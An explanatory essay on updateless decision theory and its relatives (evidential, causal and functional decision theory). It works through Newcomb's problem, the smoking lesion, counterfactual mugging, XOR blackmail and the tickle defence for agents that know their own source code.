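# Updateless decision theory and the correlations between an agent's choices and its own source code

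## Two decision theories, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for an agent that is a computer program and knows its own source code. The source code is the complete description of the program, including the agent's goals. UDT is part of a dispute, in print since 1969, about facts that are correlated with an agent's choice but not caused by it.

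Suppose a program must choose between two outputs, A and B. Its records show that most other programs that chose A in the same situation came to some harm, but it knows that an earlier factor caused both the choice and the harm. Since choosing A does not cause the harm, it seems sensible not to count the harm against A. However, a second machine running the same code will output A if this one does, and a person who has read the code can predict the output and act on the prediction. The program's output causes neither the copy's output nor the prediction, yet it would be odd to ignore them. Readers of UDT usually take it to disregard the harm but take the copy and the prediction into account. It is not obvious that one rule can do both, and the debate over this question uses terms and examples from two older decision theories.

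### Evidential and causal decision theory

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent following either evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. An EDT agent uses probabilities conditional on performing the act, so in effect it judges each act by how good the news of having done it would be. A CDT agent counts only the act's expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause.

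The disagreement comes down to one factor in a formula, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make plain. Let s be a hidden state of the world: the agent cannot see it and the act does not influence it, but it may influence the act. Write u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when the state is s (an average, if a and s together leave the outcome open). In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the act a with the highest value of

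EDT: Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent does a, and P(s) is its probability before the agent considers what it is about to do. Causal theorists argue that an act under the agent's direct control should not change its beliefs about things the act does not cause. Evidential theorists reply that if the act is more likely under some hidden states than others, then performing it is evidence about the state, regardless of whether the act causes the state. Causal theorists have written their formula in several ways. In one version, which uses Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, the agent imagines setting its act directly, so that the act no longer depends on anything that normally influences it.

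One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, but has no effect on it. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second toss from the first, because the bias *screens off* one toss from the other. In general, C screens off A from B when P(B | A, C) = P(B | C), so for someone who knows C, learning A doesn't change the probability of B. For someone who doesn't know C, A remains evidence about B.

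### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle on which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record, whom later writers often call Omega, has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

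Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider a predictor who is right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full. Its choice cannot change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, and it takes both boxes. The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate, since with these payoffs EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

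One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. Many causal theorists add that the problem rewards irrational people, which is no reason to become irrational. In a 2009 survey of philosophers cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and the remaining 47.3% committed to neither.

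The predictor in Newcomb's problem is more plausible if the agent is a program. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor may have access to an AI's source code. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) observes that anyone could predict a digital agent's choice perfectly by running a copy of it on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings. He sets this case aside because he thinks the standard problem concerns humans, but it is the central case for UDT.

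### The smoking lesion

EDT does well in Newcomb's problem if the goal is to make money, but the smoking lesion is a problem for it. In this hypothetical case, a lesion causes cancer and also tends to make people smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than abstainers even though smoking does not cause cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking, but cannot tell whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke.

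Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100. Among 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion and 180 of them smoke, as do 80 of the other 800. So 180 of the 260 smokers have the lesion, and P(lesion | smoke) is about 0.69. Only 20 of the 740 abstainers have it, so P(lesion | abstain) is about 0.03.

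| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion under EDT | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| EDT score | 10 − 69 = −59 | −3 |
| Probability of the lesion under CDT | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CDT score | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |

The EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent smokes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, identifies the question about the population that each set of scores answers correctly. The EDT scores are the averages a survey would find among people who smoke and among people who don't. The CDT scores are the averages that would result if somebody made everyone smoke, or made everyone abstain. Statisticians call the gap confounding, and a doctor who advised patients to abstain based on the survey would be making a textbook mistake.

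That is roughly why most people think the agent should smoke. Neal knows of nobody who disagrees, but some people do. In the comments under *The Smoking Lesion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that abstaining improves your chances of avoiding cancer in the same sense that one-boxing improves your chances of getting the million, and that anyone who wants to win should abstain and one-box.

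The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, since an agent with the lesion is certain to get cancer whether or not she smokes, and an agent without it cannot get cancer. An EDT agent abstains only because she does not know whether she has the lesion. If she knew, she would smoke in either case, since −90 beats −100 and +10 beats 0. Defenders of EDT rely on this point in their "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who notices her own craving for a cigarette already has evidence that she has the lesion, and that smoking adds nothing to that evidence.

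Smoking does cause lung cancer, and readers of the smoking lesion example have trouble forgetting it. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version about toxoplasmosis, in which a parasite has unpleasant effects on its hosts and also attracts them to cats. The agent is offered a kitten to pet. Petting it would be pleasant and cannot transmit the parasite, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have it. The structure is the same, and an agent following EDT again abstains.

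### The lesion and the predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares give the smoking lesion the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for not dying of cancer, which makes the similarity between the two problems clear. In both, a fact that the agent's act cannot change determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent chooses only whether to take a small, certain one. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in the 1970s that a rational agent must therefore treat the problems alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and abstaining, but many people want to one-box and smoke.

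Yudkowsky and Soares defend that combination with a test. A CDT agent will accept a binding promise to one-box if it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast, because the promise causes the predictor to fill the box. She will refuse a binding promise never to smoke, even if it takes effect before any cancer spreads, because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without reducing her risk of cancer. So by CDT's own standards, the cases differ in some way that matters. They argue that the difference is that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

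The test is a good one, but it assumes a predictor whose forecast would follow the promise. Sjölander shows how much this assumption matters. He imagines a policy-maker who imposes a decision theory on a whole population, and asks which theory would leave people better off on average. In the smoking lesion, CDT would (−10 against −20 on the numbers above), since the policy-maker's choice doesn't affect who has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on the predictor. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education will make the same forecasts whichever theory is imposed, so CDT does better. If the predictor can detect the imposed theory, EDT does better if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here one in a thousand.

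Neal draws much the same distinction among predictors. A predictor who uses statistics about categories of people, such as churchgoers or readers of certain books, is exploiting common causes, and he thinks two-boxing is then as clearly right as smoking. But if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it gives each an even chance, and cares about the original's winnings either way, one-boxing carries a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000,000, so even a CDT agent takes one box. The labels "predictor" and "lesion" therefore don't quite fit the two kinds of correlation, since some predictors rely on common causes, much as in the smoking lesion.

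### Where a lesion might act

The smoking lesion problem is usually stated without specifying how the lesion causes smoking. That may be good enough for a human agent, but if the agent is a program, one has to ask which part of it the lesion affects.

The lesion might act on the agent's desires. Yudkowsky and Soares read the problem this way, with a lesion that makes people love smoking, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed, quoted by Neal, thinks this is the only sensible reading. Ahmed argues that the lesion makes people smoke whether or not they have heard that smoking is a sign of it, and that a preference for one decision theory over another could not have that effect on people who see no conflict between the theories. In a program, a desire is part of the utility function, which is part of the source code.

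A lesion might instead act on behaviour after the program has run, so that the program outputs "abstain" but a later fault makes the agent smoke anyway. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion* described a similar case, in which a lamp on your head takes no input from your brain but, when it blinks red, leaves you feeling that you decided it should. He saw no decision there for a theory to guide. Sjölander argues that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, their theory and their beliefs about the world would determine what they did, so a lesion that affected neither could not affect who smoked. A correlation that arises after the program has run, or through impulse alone, must therefore come from people who do not choose by either theory, which raises the question of what their behaviour shows about an agent who does.

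The remaining possibility is that the lesion helped determine the program. Neal argues, against Ahmed, that this is coherent. In his story, everybody wants to smoke and knows about the correlation, and interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The only explanation left is that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that favours smoking. Ellery Eells had objected that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that careful people have held opposite views on Newcomb's problem for decades, so at least some of them have settled on the wrong rule and stuck to it. He admits that his story is rather implausible, and that his verdict that one should smoke is an intuitive judgement which an evidential theorist might not share.

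A commenter on the LessWrong post applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. In this version, Omega decides in advance whether you will get the million, then hides a device in the box that causes you to make the matching choice by giving you ordinary thoughts. The commenter would one-box, and said that anyone who agrees should also refuse to smoke. Another commenter replied that nobody in this scenario decides anything.

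Given the same probabilities, neither the EDT formula's scores nor the CDT formula's scores depend on where the lesion acts, because neither formula has a term for how the lesion affects the choice. A program that can read its own source code has more information. If the lesion produces a taste for cigarettes, the program can find that taste in its utility function. If the lesion causes a fault in the wiring downstream of the code, the program will not find it by reading the code. If the lesion shaped the code, the program can read all of it and may still be unable to tell that a lesion was involved. Whether the program should smoke may depend on which of these cases is intended.

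## How updateless decision theory chooses

Wei Dai set out the first version of UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in August 2009, before the theory had its name. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that records all its memories and sensory data, and it must produce an output string Y. Answering "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S ought to be. Dai compares possible outputs by asking what would follow if S returned each one when given X.

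Dai first considers the consequences of S's output for other computations. If a larger program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y and continues. Dai treats the physical universe as one of these larger programs, a *world-program* that runs S at some point. The AI may not know which program its universe is, so its designers give it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over their *execution histories*, E1, E2, E3 and so on. An execution history is the full record of what happens when a program runs.

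When an input arrives, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It works out how each world-program would then run. It usually can't be certain, so it ends up with a probability distribution P_Y over the possible combinations of histories.
3. It scores Y by the average utility of those combinations, Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …).
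4. It repeats this for every possible output and returns the one with the highest score, which Dai calls Y*.

The distribution in step 2 comes from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that forms beliefs about the consequences of a given output. He doesn't explain how it works, and he describes reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. He calls the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a placeholder. Translating human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs is a second open problem.

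The source code, the list of world-programs and the utility function all stay fixed while the algorithm compares outputs. If the AI's preferences about one world-program do not depend on what happens in another, U breaks down into a weight w for each program and a utility u for each way the program might run. The weights then serve as a prior, and the score of an output is

UDT: Σᵢ w(Pᵢ) × u(Pᵢ, supposing S(X) = Y)

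where u is an average if the AI is unsure how Pᵢ would run. Y does not appear in the weights. It appears only in the supposition about what S returns, and that supposition concerns this very code, not some other program put in its place. Since the code is deterministic, S(X) has only one true value, and the algorithm has to make sense of false suppositions about all the others. Later versions of UDT try to do this with formal proofs.

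### Counterfactual mugging

According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

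Dai writes the problem as a world-program, given here in slightly simplified form:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The AI gives half weight to each of this program's two runs, one for heads and one for tails. Suppose the prediction is always right. If S("heads") is "give", the heads run ends with $0 and the tails run with $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If S("heads") is "refuse", both runs end with $100. The algorithm therefore gives Omega the money.

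Omega's prediction doesn't have to be very accurate for giving to win. Let g be the probability that Omega predicts "give" if S gives, and r the probability that it predicts "give" if S refuses. Giving scores 50 + 5,000g and refusing scores 100 + 5,000r, so giving wins whenever g exceeds r by more than 0.01. Dai leaves it to the AI to inspect the prediction routine and judge its accuracy.

An agent that updated on the coin before choosing would give the tails run a probability of zero, compare $0 with $100, and keep its money. Dai's algorithm keeps the tails run in its calculation. It uses the input "heads" to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and the tails run depends on that output through the prediction. *UDT1.01* (2024), a post that reviews the theory's history, describes observations as a way for the agent to locate itself in the tree of possibilities without ruling out the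 rest of the tree.

A UDT agent still takes evidence into account. A run that never calls S on input X, and does not depend on S(X) in any other way, adds the same amount to every output's score, so the algorithm can skip it without changing which output scores highest. Ordinary updating would delete the run and scale up the weights of the rest, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. After one red ball, its best output is 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give, because only the runs that began with a red ball call S with that history.

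Whether the agent ought to pay Omega is a separate question. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) concedes that acting updatelessly is, to a first approximation, bad by the agent's own current judgment, and looks for reasons that might persuade somebody who does not already follow UDT. One reason is a general commitment, made in advance, to act as one would have wanted to commit. This gives an agent no reason to pay if it meets Omega before it has had a chance to commit to anything. Another reason is that the agent cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails. Dai's algorithm builds in this concern, since U ranges over the histories of all the world-programs, including those that the AI's observations seem to rule out.

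The treatment of copies and predictors does not depend on any of this. Timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory by Yudkowsky, also accounts for them. But as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, a TDT agent does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### From single outputs to whole policies

About six months after the first post, Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. He had assumed that an agent who chose the best output for each input would produce the best overall pattern of outputs, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

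Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. The first version of the algorithm, now called UDT1 or UDT1.0, takes the input "1" and compares A with B. The situation favours neither letter, because the copy with the input "2" reasons symmetrically. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

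The corrected version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It ranks complete policies, and in this problem there are four:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies rank the policies and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy, say A on "1" and B on "2". Each copy looks at its own number only after choosing the policy, then does what the policy prescribes. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restates both versions formally and presents UDT1.1 as an improvement.

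Some readers of the correction doubted that UDT1 fails here. One pointed out that a UDT1 agent would earn the $20 if, according to its mathematical intuition, A leads to success on input "1" and B does on input "2". Another replied that this was cheating, because it meant picking the right strategy first and then calling it intuition. I think the second reader was right about what an explanation requires, but the exchange also shows how much of UDT's behaviour depends on the mathematical intuition, which nobody has specified.

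*UDT1.01* presents the problem as a game between versions of the agent in different situations. They share the same goal but can still get stuck where no single version can improve the outcome by changing its own move, although a joint change would. UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing all the moves at once. In the post's notation, π is a policy and e is an *environment*, which assigns each next observation a probability that depends on the observations so far and the entire policy. The agent follows the π with the highest expected utility in e.

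Comparing every policy takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible observations, two possible actions and only ten time steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so about 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare. The post's second objection, which bears more directly on the smoking lesion, is that all the agent's knowledge of the world is in e from the start, and the theory does not explain where it came from. If somebody wrote an environment in which a policy of smoking made the lesion more likely, an agent using UDT1.1 would not smoke. Any argument for ignoring the lesion therefore has to rest on how the world should be described.

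### Which correlations enter the calculation

In Dai's description of the world as a program, the most direct way for something to depend on the AI's output is for the world-program to call S and use the result. A different subroutine, S′, can also depend on it. If S′ always gives the same output as S for the same input, then supposing that S returns Y on X means supposing that S′ does too, even if the two share no code. Dai also mentions looser relationships, such as a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on some inputs but not others.

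These are *logical correlations*, which hold because two processes compute the same function or related ones. A *statistical correlation* is an association found in a population, whatever produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with pocket calculators. If one working calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so will another on the far side of the universe, and if the sum were different, both displays would be different. Suppose instead that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

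Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can both be written as short world-programs:

```
def newcomb():
    box = 1000000 if Predict(S, "boxes") == "one-box" else 0
    return box if S("boxes") == "one-box" else box + 1000

def lesion(gene):
    health = -100 if gene == "lesion" else 0
    return health + 10 if S("cigarette") == "smoke" else health
```

In the first program, S's output matters twice, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the agent takes it. In the second, it matters only when the agent lights the cigarette or doesn't. The value of `gene` comes from a table of who has the lesion, and nothing that fills in the table calls S or anything equivalent to it. With the numbers used earlier for the two problems, the results are:

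| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the large payoff | Predict(S, "boxes") | the gene table |
| Does it vary with S's output? | Yes | No |
| Score for taking the small prize | $11,000 | −10 |
| Score for declining it | $990,000 | −20 |
| Output | one-box | smoke |

The first column contains the EDT agent's scores and the second the CDT agent's, but the algorithm follows one rule throughout. Its formula has the same form as CDT's, which weights each hidden state by P(s), a probability that does not depend on the act. The two differ in what counts as a hidden state. For a CDT agent, the contents of the box are part of the state, so they stay fixed when it compares acts. For a UDT agent, the state is the world-program and its starting data, and the program computes the contents of the box from S. The lesion is in the starting data, so its probability stays at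 0.2 whatever S returns.

A UDT agent therefore does not always take one box. If the predictor looks up its forecast in a table using only the agent's age, sex and education, the case is much like the lesion, and the algorithm takes both boxes. A predictor with a rough model of S is an intermediate case, to which the one-in-a-thousand threshold given earlier applies.

The program also leaves out the other smokers, whose behaviour created the correlation. They could be added, but their choices would come from other code, so supposing that S returns "smoke" would not change what they do. If they were all running S on the same input, they would all make the same choice, and a survey could not compare smokers with abstainers.

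A weak point of this calculation is that it treats the gene as a value the program receives before it starts. Suppose instead that one long program computes the whole history of the universe, including the agent's genes and the events that later lead to a call to S. The AI can't follow the whole run, so it has to guess using its mathematical intuition. If it treats "S returns smoke" as evidence about the earlier part of the run, the probability of the lesion will change with Y, and the statistical correlation will return. Dai writes of the *consequences* of an output, which suggests he did not intend this, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

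### Functional decision theory and its graph

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed partly from Dai's ideas, addresses this weak point by adding a graph. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes. It models the world as a graph of variables joined by arrows, and one variable is that output. To evaluate an option, the agent sets this variable to the option, recalculates everything downstream, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent does the same with a different variable, its own physical act.

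In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from the output to the act but none runs to cancer, so the agent smokes. These choices depend on having the right graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one knows how to work out such a graph from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Statisticians have reasonably good methods for finding out what causes what, but no comparable method exists for finding out what depends on a function's output.

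The missing arrow simplifies the paper's detailed treatment of the lesion. The lesion makes people love smoking, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent two possible utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Her decision procedure takes her utility function into account, so she might be computing either of two functions. The lesion determines which one controls her act, and she cannot tell which it is.

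Take the agent who does have the lesion, and let p be the probability she gives to having it. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and her chance of surviving is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it. Let q be the probability that the function she would compute without the lesion recommends smoking. Her two options are then worth

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

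Setting the output of her function does not change p. It changes what she does only if that function is in control, that is, only if she has the lesion. The second term is therefore the same in both lines, and smoking is better by p × $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT gives the popular answer, but they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. One of their objections is that the EDT agent is misled. If everyone in her population followed EDT, no one would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Her statistics could be accurate only if the people around her decided in some other way and she did not know it. They also agree with Ellery Eells that it is unrealistic for an agent to be so ignorant of her own desires. This objection is especially strong when the agent uses UDT, since a program that knows its own source code would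 find the taste for smoking there.

They replace it with XOR blackmail, a case in which self-knowledge doesn't rescue the EDT agent. A homeowner may have termites, and an honest predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has termites, or she will pay the predictor on receiving the letter. If she pays after getting the letter, she can't have termites, so an EDT agent pays. *UDT1.01* uses a 1% chance of termites, $10,000 for repairs and a demand for $100. A policy of paying brings the letter 99% of the time and costs $199 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $100. In Dai's terms, the letter depends on S and the termites do not. Her policy can change how often she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so an updateless agent refuses.

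### Dai's reservations about FDT

FDT is often described as a version of UDT. LessWrong's entry on UDT lists two differences. The first, that FDT lacks the UDT1.1 correction, is largely a matter of presentation, since Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version also chooses among policies. The second is that FDT uses reasoning in the style of causal graphs to handle false logical suppositions. The entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse this and hopes for an approach based on evidential conditioning.

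Dai confirmed this in a comment on *Disentangling four motivations*. He doesn't object to calling FDT a version of UDT, but he declined to co-author the FDT paper because the theory relies on logical counterfactuals, which he thinks may be unnecessary. A logical counterfactual describes what would be true if S returned Y. The alternative is a logical conditional, the probability of an outcome given that S returns Y. An EDT agent would use logical conditionals if it were uncertain about mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT along these lines, but they know of no formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic.

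Dai has also become less confident in UDT as a whole. In 2023, he wrote that he was not sure it was even on the right track, and he listed how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals among its unsolved problems. The choice between conditionals and counterfactuals directly affects the smoking lesion problem. In FDT's graph, no arrow leads from the function's output to the lesion, so the lesion keeps its probability. An agent that conditions on its own output has no such graph, but Dai thought it could still disregard the lesion because it knows its own source code.

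## Whether knowing your own source code makes the lesion irrelevant

An EDT agent abstains in the smoking lesion problem because smoking would be bad news about her health. A program that has read its own source code may have had that news already. If the lesion influences a program's choice only by influencing its code, a program that knows the code has nothing more to learn about the lesion from what it chooses. Written out with c for the agent's code and a for its act, the argument runs as follows:

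1. The lesion affects the act only through the code, so P(a | c, lesion) = P(a | c).
2. The agent knows its code, so all its probabilities are conditional on c.
3. The act therefore tells the agent nothing more about the lesion, so P(lesion | a, c) = P(lesion | c).

The conclusion follows by Bayes' theorem, which gives

P(lesion | a, c) = P(lesion | c) × P(a | c, lesion) / P(a | c)

If the lesion acts only through the code, the last two terms cancel, and the code screens off the act from the lesion. The formula divides by P(a | c), so it works only for acts that have nonzero probability given the code, and this condition is a problem for programs.

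Write q for P(lesion | c), the probability of the lesion once the agent has read its code. With the payoffs used so far, +10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, EDT scores the two acts as

Smoke: 10 − 100q

Abstain: −100q

Smoking scores exactly 10 more than abstaining, whatever q is. Reading the code may still be unpleasant, because if it is the sort of code that people with the lesion tend to have, q might be 0.69, and the scores would be −59 for smoking and −69 for abstaining. Without self-knowledge, the EDT agent gave abstaining a score of −3. An agent that has read such code can no longer give abstaining that score, because it will think it probably has the lesion whichever act it chooses.

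### The tickle defence

Philosophers used this argument to defend EDT long before anyone applied it to programs. In their version, the tickle defence, the smoker's craving takes the place of the source code. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a "tickle" is a reliable signal of some underlying state.

A lesion need not produce any particular sensation, so Ellery Eells gave the defence a more general form in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to act in a certain way only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that she believes this and knows her own beliefs and desires. That knowledge is her "metatickle", and it plays the same role as the source code in the argument above. The defence changes the information that goes into EDT's formula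 but not the formula itself. Accordingly, the 1986 paper *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats it as a defence of evidential theories "unrevised", in contrast to the view that only a causal theory can handle every problem of this kind.

Eells's assumption is an addition to the usual story. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book on evidential decision theory, mentions only "separate causal mechanisms" for smoking and cancer. Eells can rule out mechanisms that bypass beliefs and desires only because he is describing a rational agent. Someone whose lesion made her smoke against her own judgement would not be acting rationally.

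The assumption is easier to defend for a program, since only the code and the input determine its output. An agent that compares outputs instead of bodily movements can ignore any fault downstream of the code. But a craving that reaches the program as a signal from the body is part of the input, so the agent must consider it along with the code. The agent must also consider any random number the program uses, if the lesion can bias it.

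Yudkowsky gives his version of the argument in the LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. In his example, a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. An agent using his timeless decision theory (TDT) conditions on the starting state of its own computation, including its utility function, before it compares outputs. If the utility function gives smoking a positive value, the agent already knows it has the gene. Yudkowsky notes that this is Eells's tickle. He says his formulation of TDT does not cover agents that cannot observe their own utility functions.

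Yudkowsky also thinks that CDT gets the right answer here by a faulty calculation. A CDT agent without self-knowledge assigns itself the population's average risk of cancer when it considers smoking, even though smokers have a higher risk. The mistake doesn't change the agent's choice in this problem, because it affects both options equally. In Newcomb's problem, he argues, the same mistake costs the agent a million dollars.

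### How much the agent must know about itself

People cannot read their own source code, and a program might have access to only part of its own. Let I stand for whatever the agent knows about itself. EDT then recommends abstaining if

P(lesion | smoke, I) − P(lesion | abstain, I) > 0.10

The threshold is the pleasure of smoking divided by the harm of cancer, 10/100. For an agent with no self-knowledge, the difference on the left is 0.66, so self-knowledge has to remove most of it but not all. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs of $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for avoiding cancer, the threshold falls to 0.001, and the agent has to know almost everything about how the lesion could influence it.

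Suppose an agent finds that she has a taste for cigarettes, and that half of the people with this taste have the lesion. The lesion also affects how people think, in a way she cannot detect in herself. Among people with the taste, 60% of those with the lesion smoke, as do 40% of those without it. Her probability of having the lesion is therefore 0.6 if she smokes and 0.4 if she abstains. The difference is 0.2, so under EDT she abstains. If the smoking rates were 52% and 48%, the difference would be only 0.04 and she would smoke, although at the higher stakes she would still abstain.

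Evidence about whether an agent has the lesion is much less useful than knowledge of how it influences her choice. If she knows nothing about her own motives but has taken a medical test for the lesion, the original smoking rates of 90% and 10% still apply to her, so smoking remains strong evidence that she has it. Under EDT, she can smoke only if the test puts her probability of having the lesion below about 1.2% or above about 98.8%. An agent who has read her code can smoke even if the code leaves that probability at the original 20%, as long as the lesion has no other way of affecting what she does.

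This distinction helps with an objection to Yudkowsky's version. A commenter on his post imagined that everyone wants to smoke and that the gene only strengthens the desire, which makes smoking more likely. An agent who looks at her utility function will see that she values smoking, but she may not know whether she values it as much as people with the gene do or only as much as people without it. Her probability of cancer could then stay at the average she started with.

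The case shows that Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that a taste for cigarettes would always reveal the gene. But the screening-off argument doesn't require the gene to be revealed. If the agent can read the exact value in her utility function, and the gene affects her choice only through that value, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she smokes. If she can tell only that she wants a cigarette, she has learned nothing about the gene, since everyone wants one. Smoking would then be evidence of a strong desire, and so of the gene. If the smoking rates are still 90% and 10%, EDT has her abstain. The objection is therefore more serious for a person with a vague sense of her cravings than for a program that can look up the value.

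Neither version of the tickle defence requires disputing the statistics. Some defenders of EDT dispute them separately, arguing that a population of identical agents would show no correlation. Constructing a lesion problem that the tickle defence cannot resolve requires restricting what the agent knows. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* does this by describing agents without access to their source code.

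### Meta-tickles and Newcomb's problem

Eells's defence also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it implies that the agent should take both boxes. The predictor must be detecting something about the agent, perhaps a feature of how she thinks, that causes both the forecast and the choice. If this feature affects her choice through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, she learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. Two-boxing is then worth exactly $1,000 more to her than one-boxing, as it is to a CDT agent, however likely the box is to be full.

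Eells did not regard this as a drawback, because he and Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the standard version of EDT, wanted to show that EDT could agree with CDT in such cases. But the defence is a problem for anyone who prefers EDT because it one-boxes. A good predictor will foresee that an agent who reasons this way will take both boxes, and will leave the opaque box empty. To smoke and also one-box, an agent needs a reason why self-knowledge makes her choice uninformative about the lesion but not about the box.

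The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave some grounds for thinking that an evidential agent would never reach the point of two-boxing. Eells had not made clear when the agent acquires the relevant self-knowledge. Her beliefs change while she deliberates, because leaning towards taking one box is evidence that the box is full, and that evidence affects how good each option looks. Jeffrey thought that only her beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation matter. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Like Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that the correlation between her act and the contents of the box fades as she becomes certain of what she will do.

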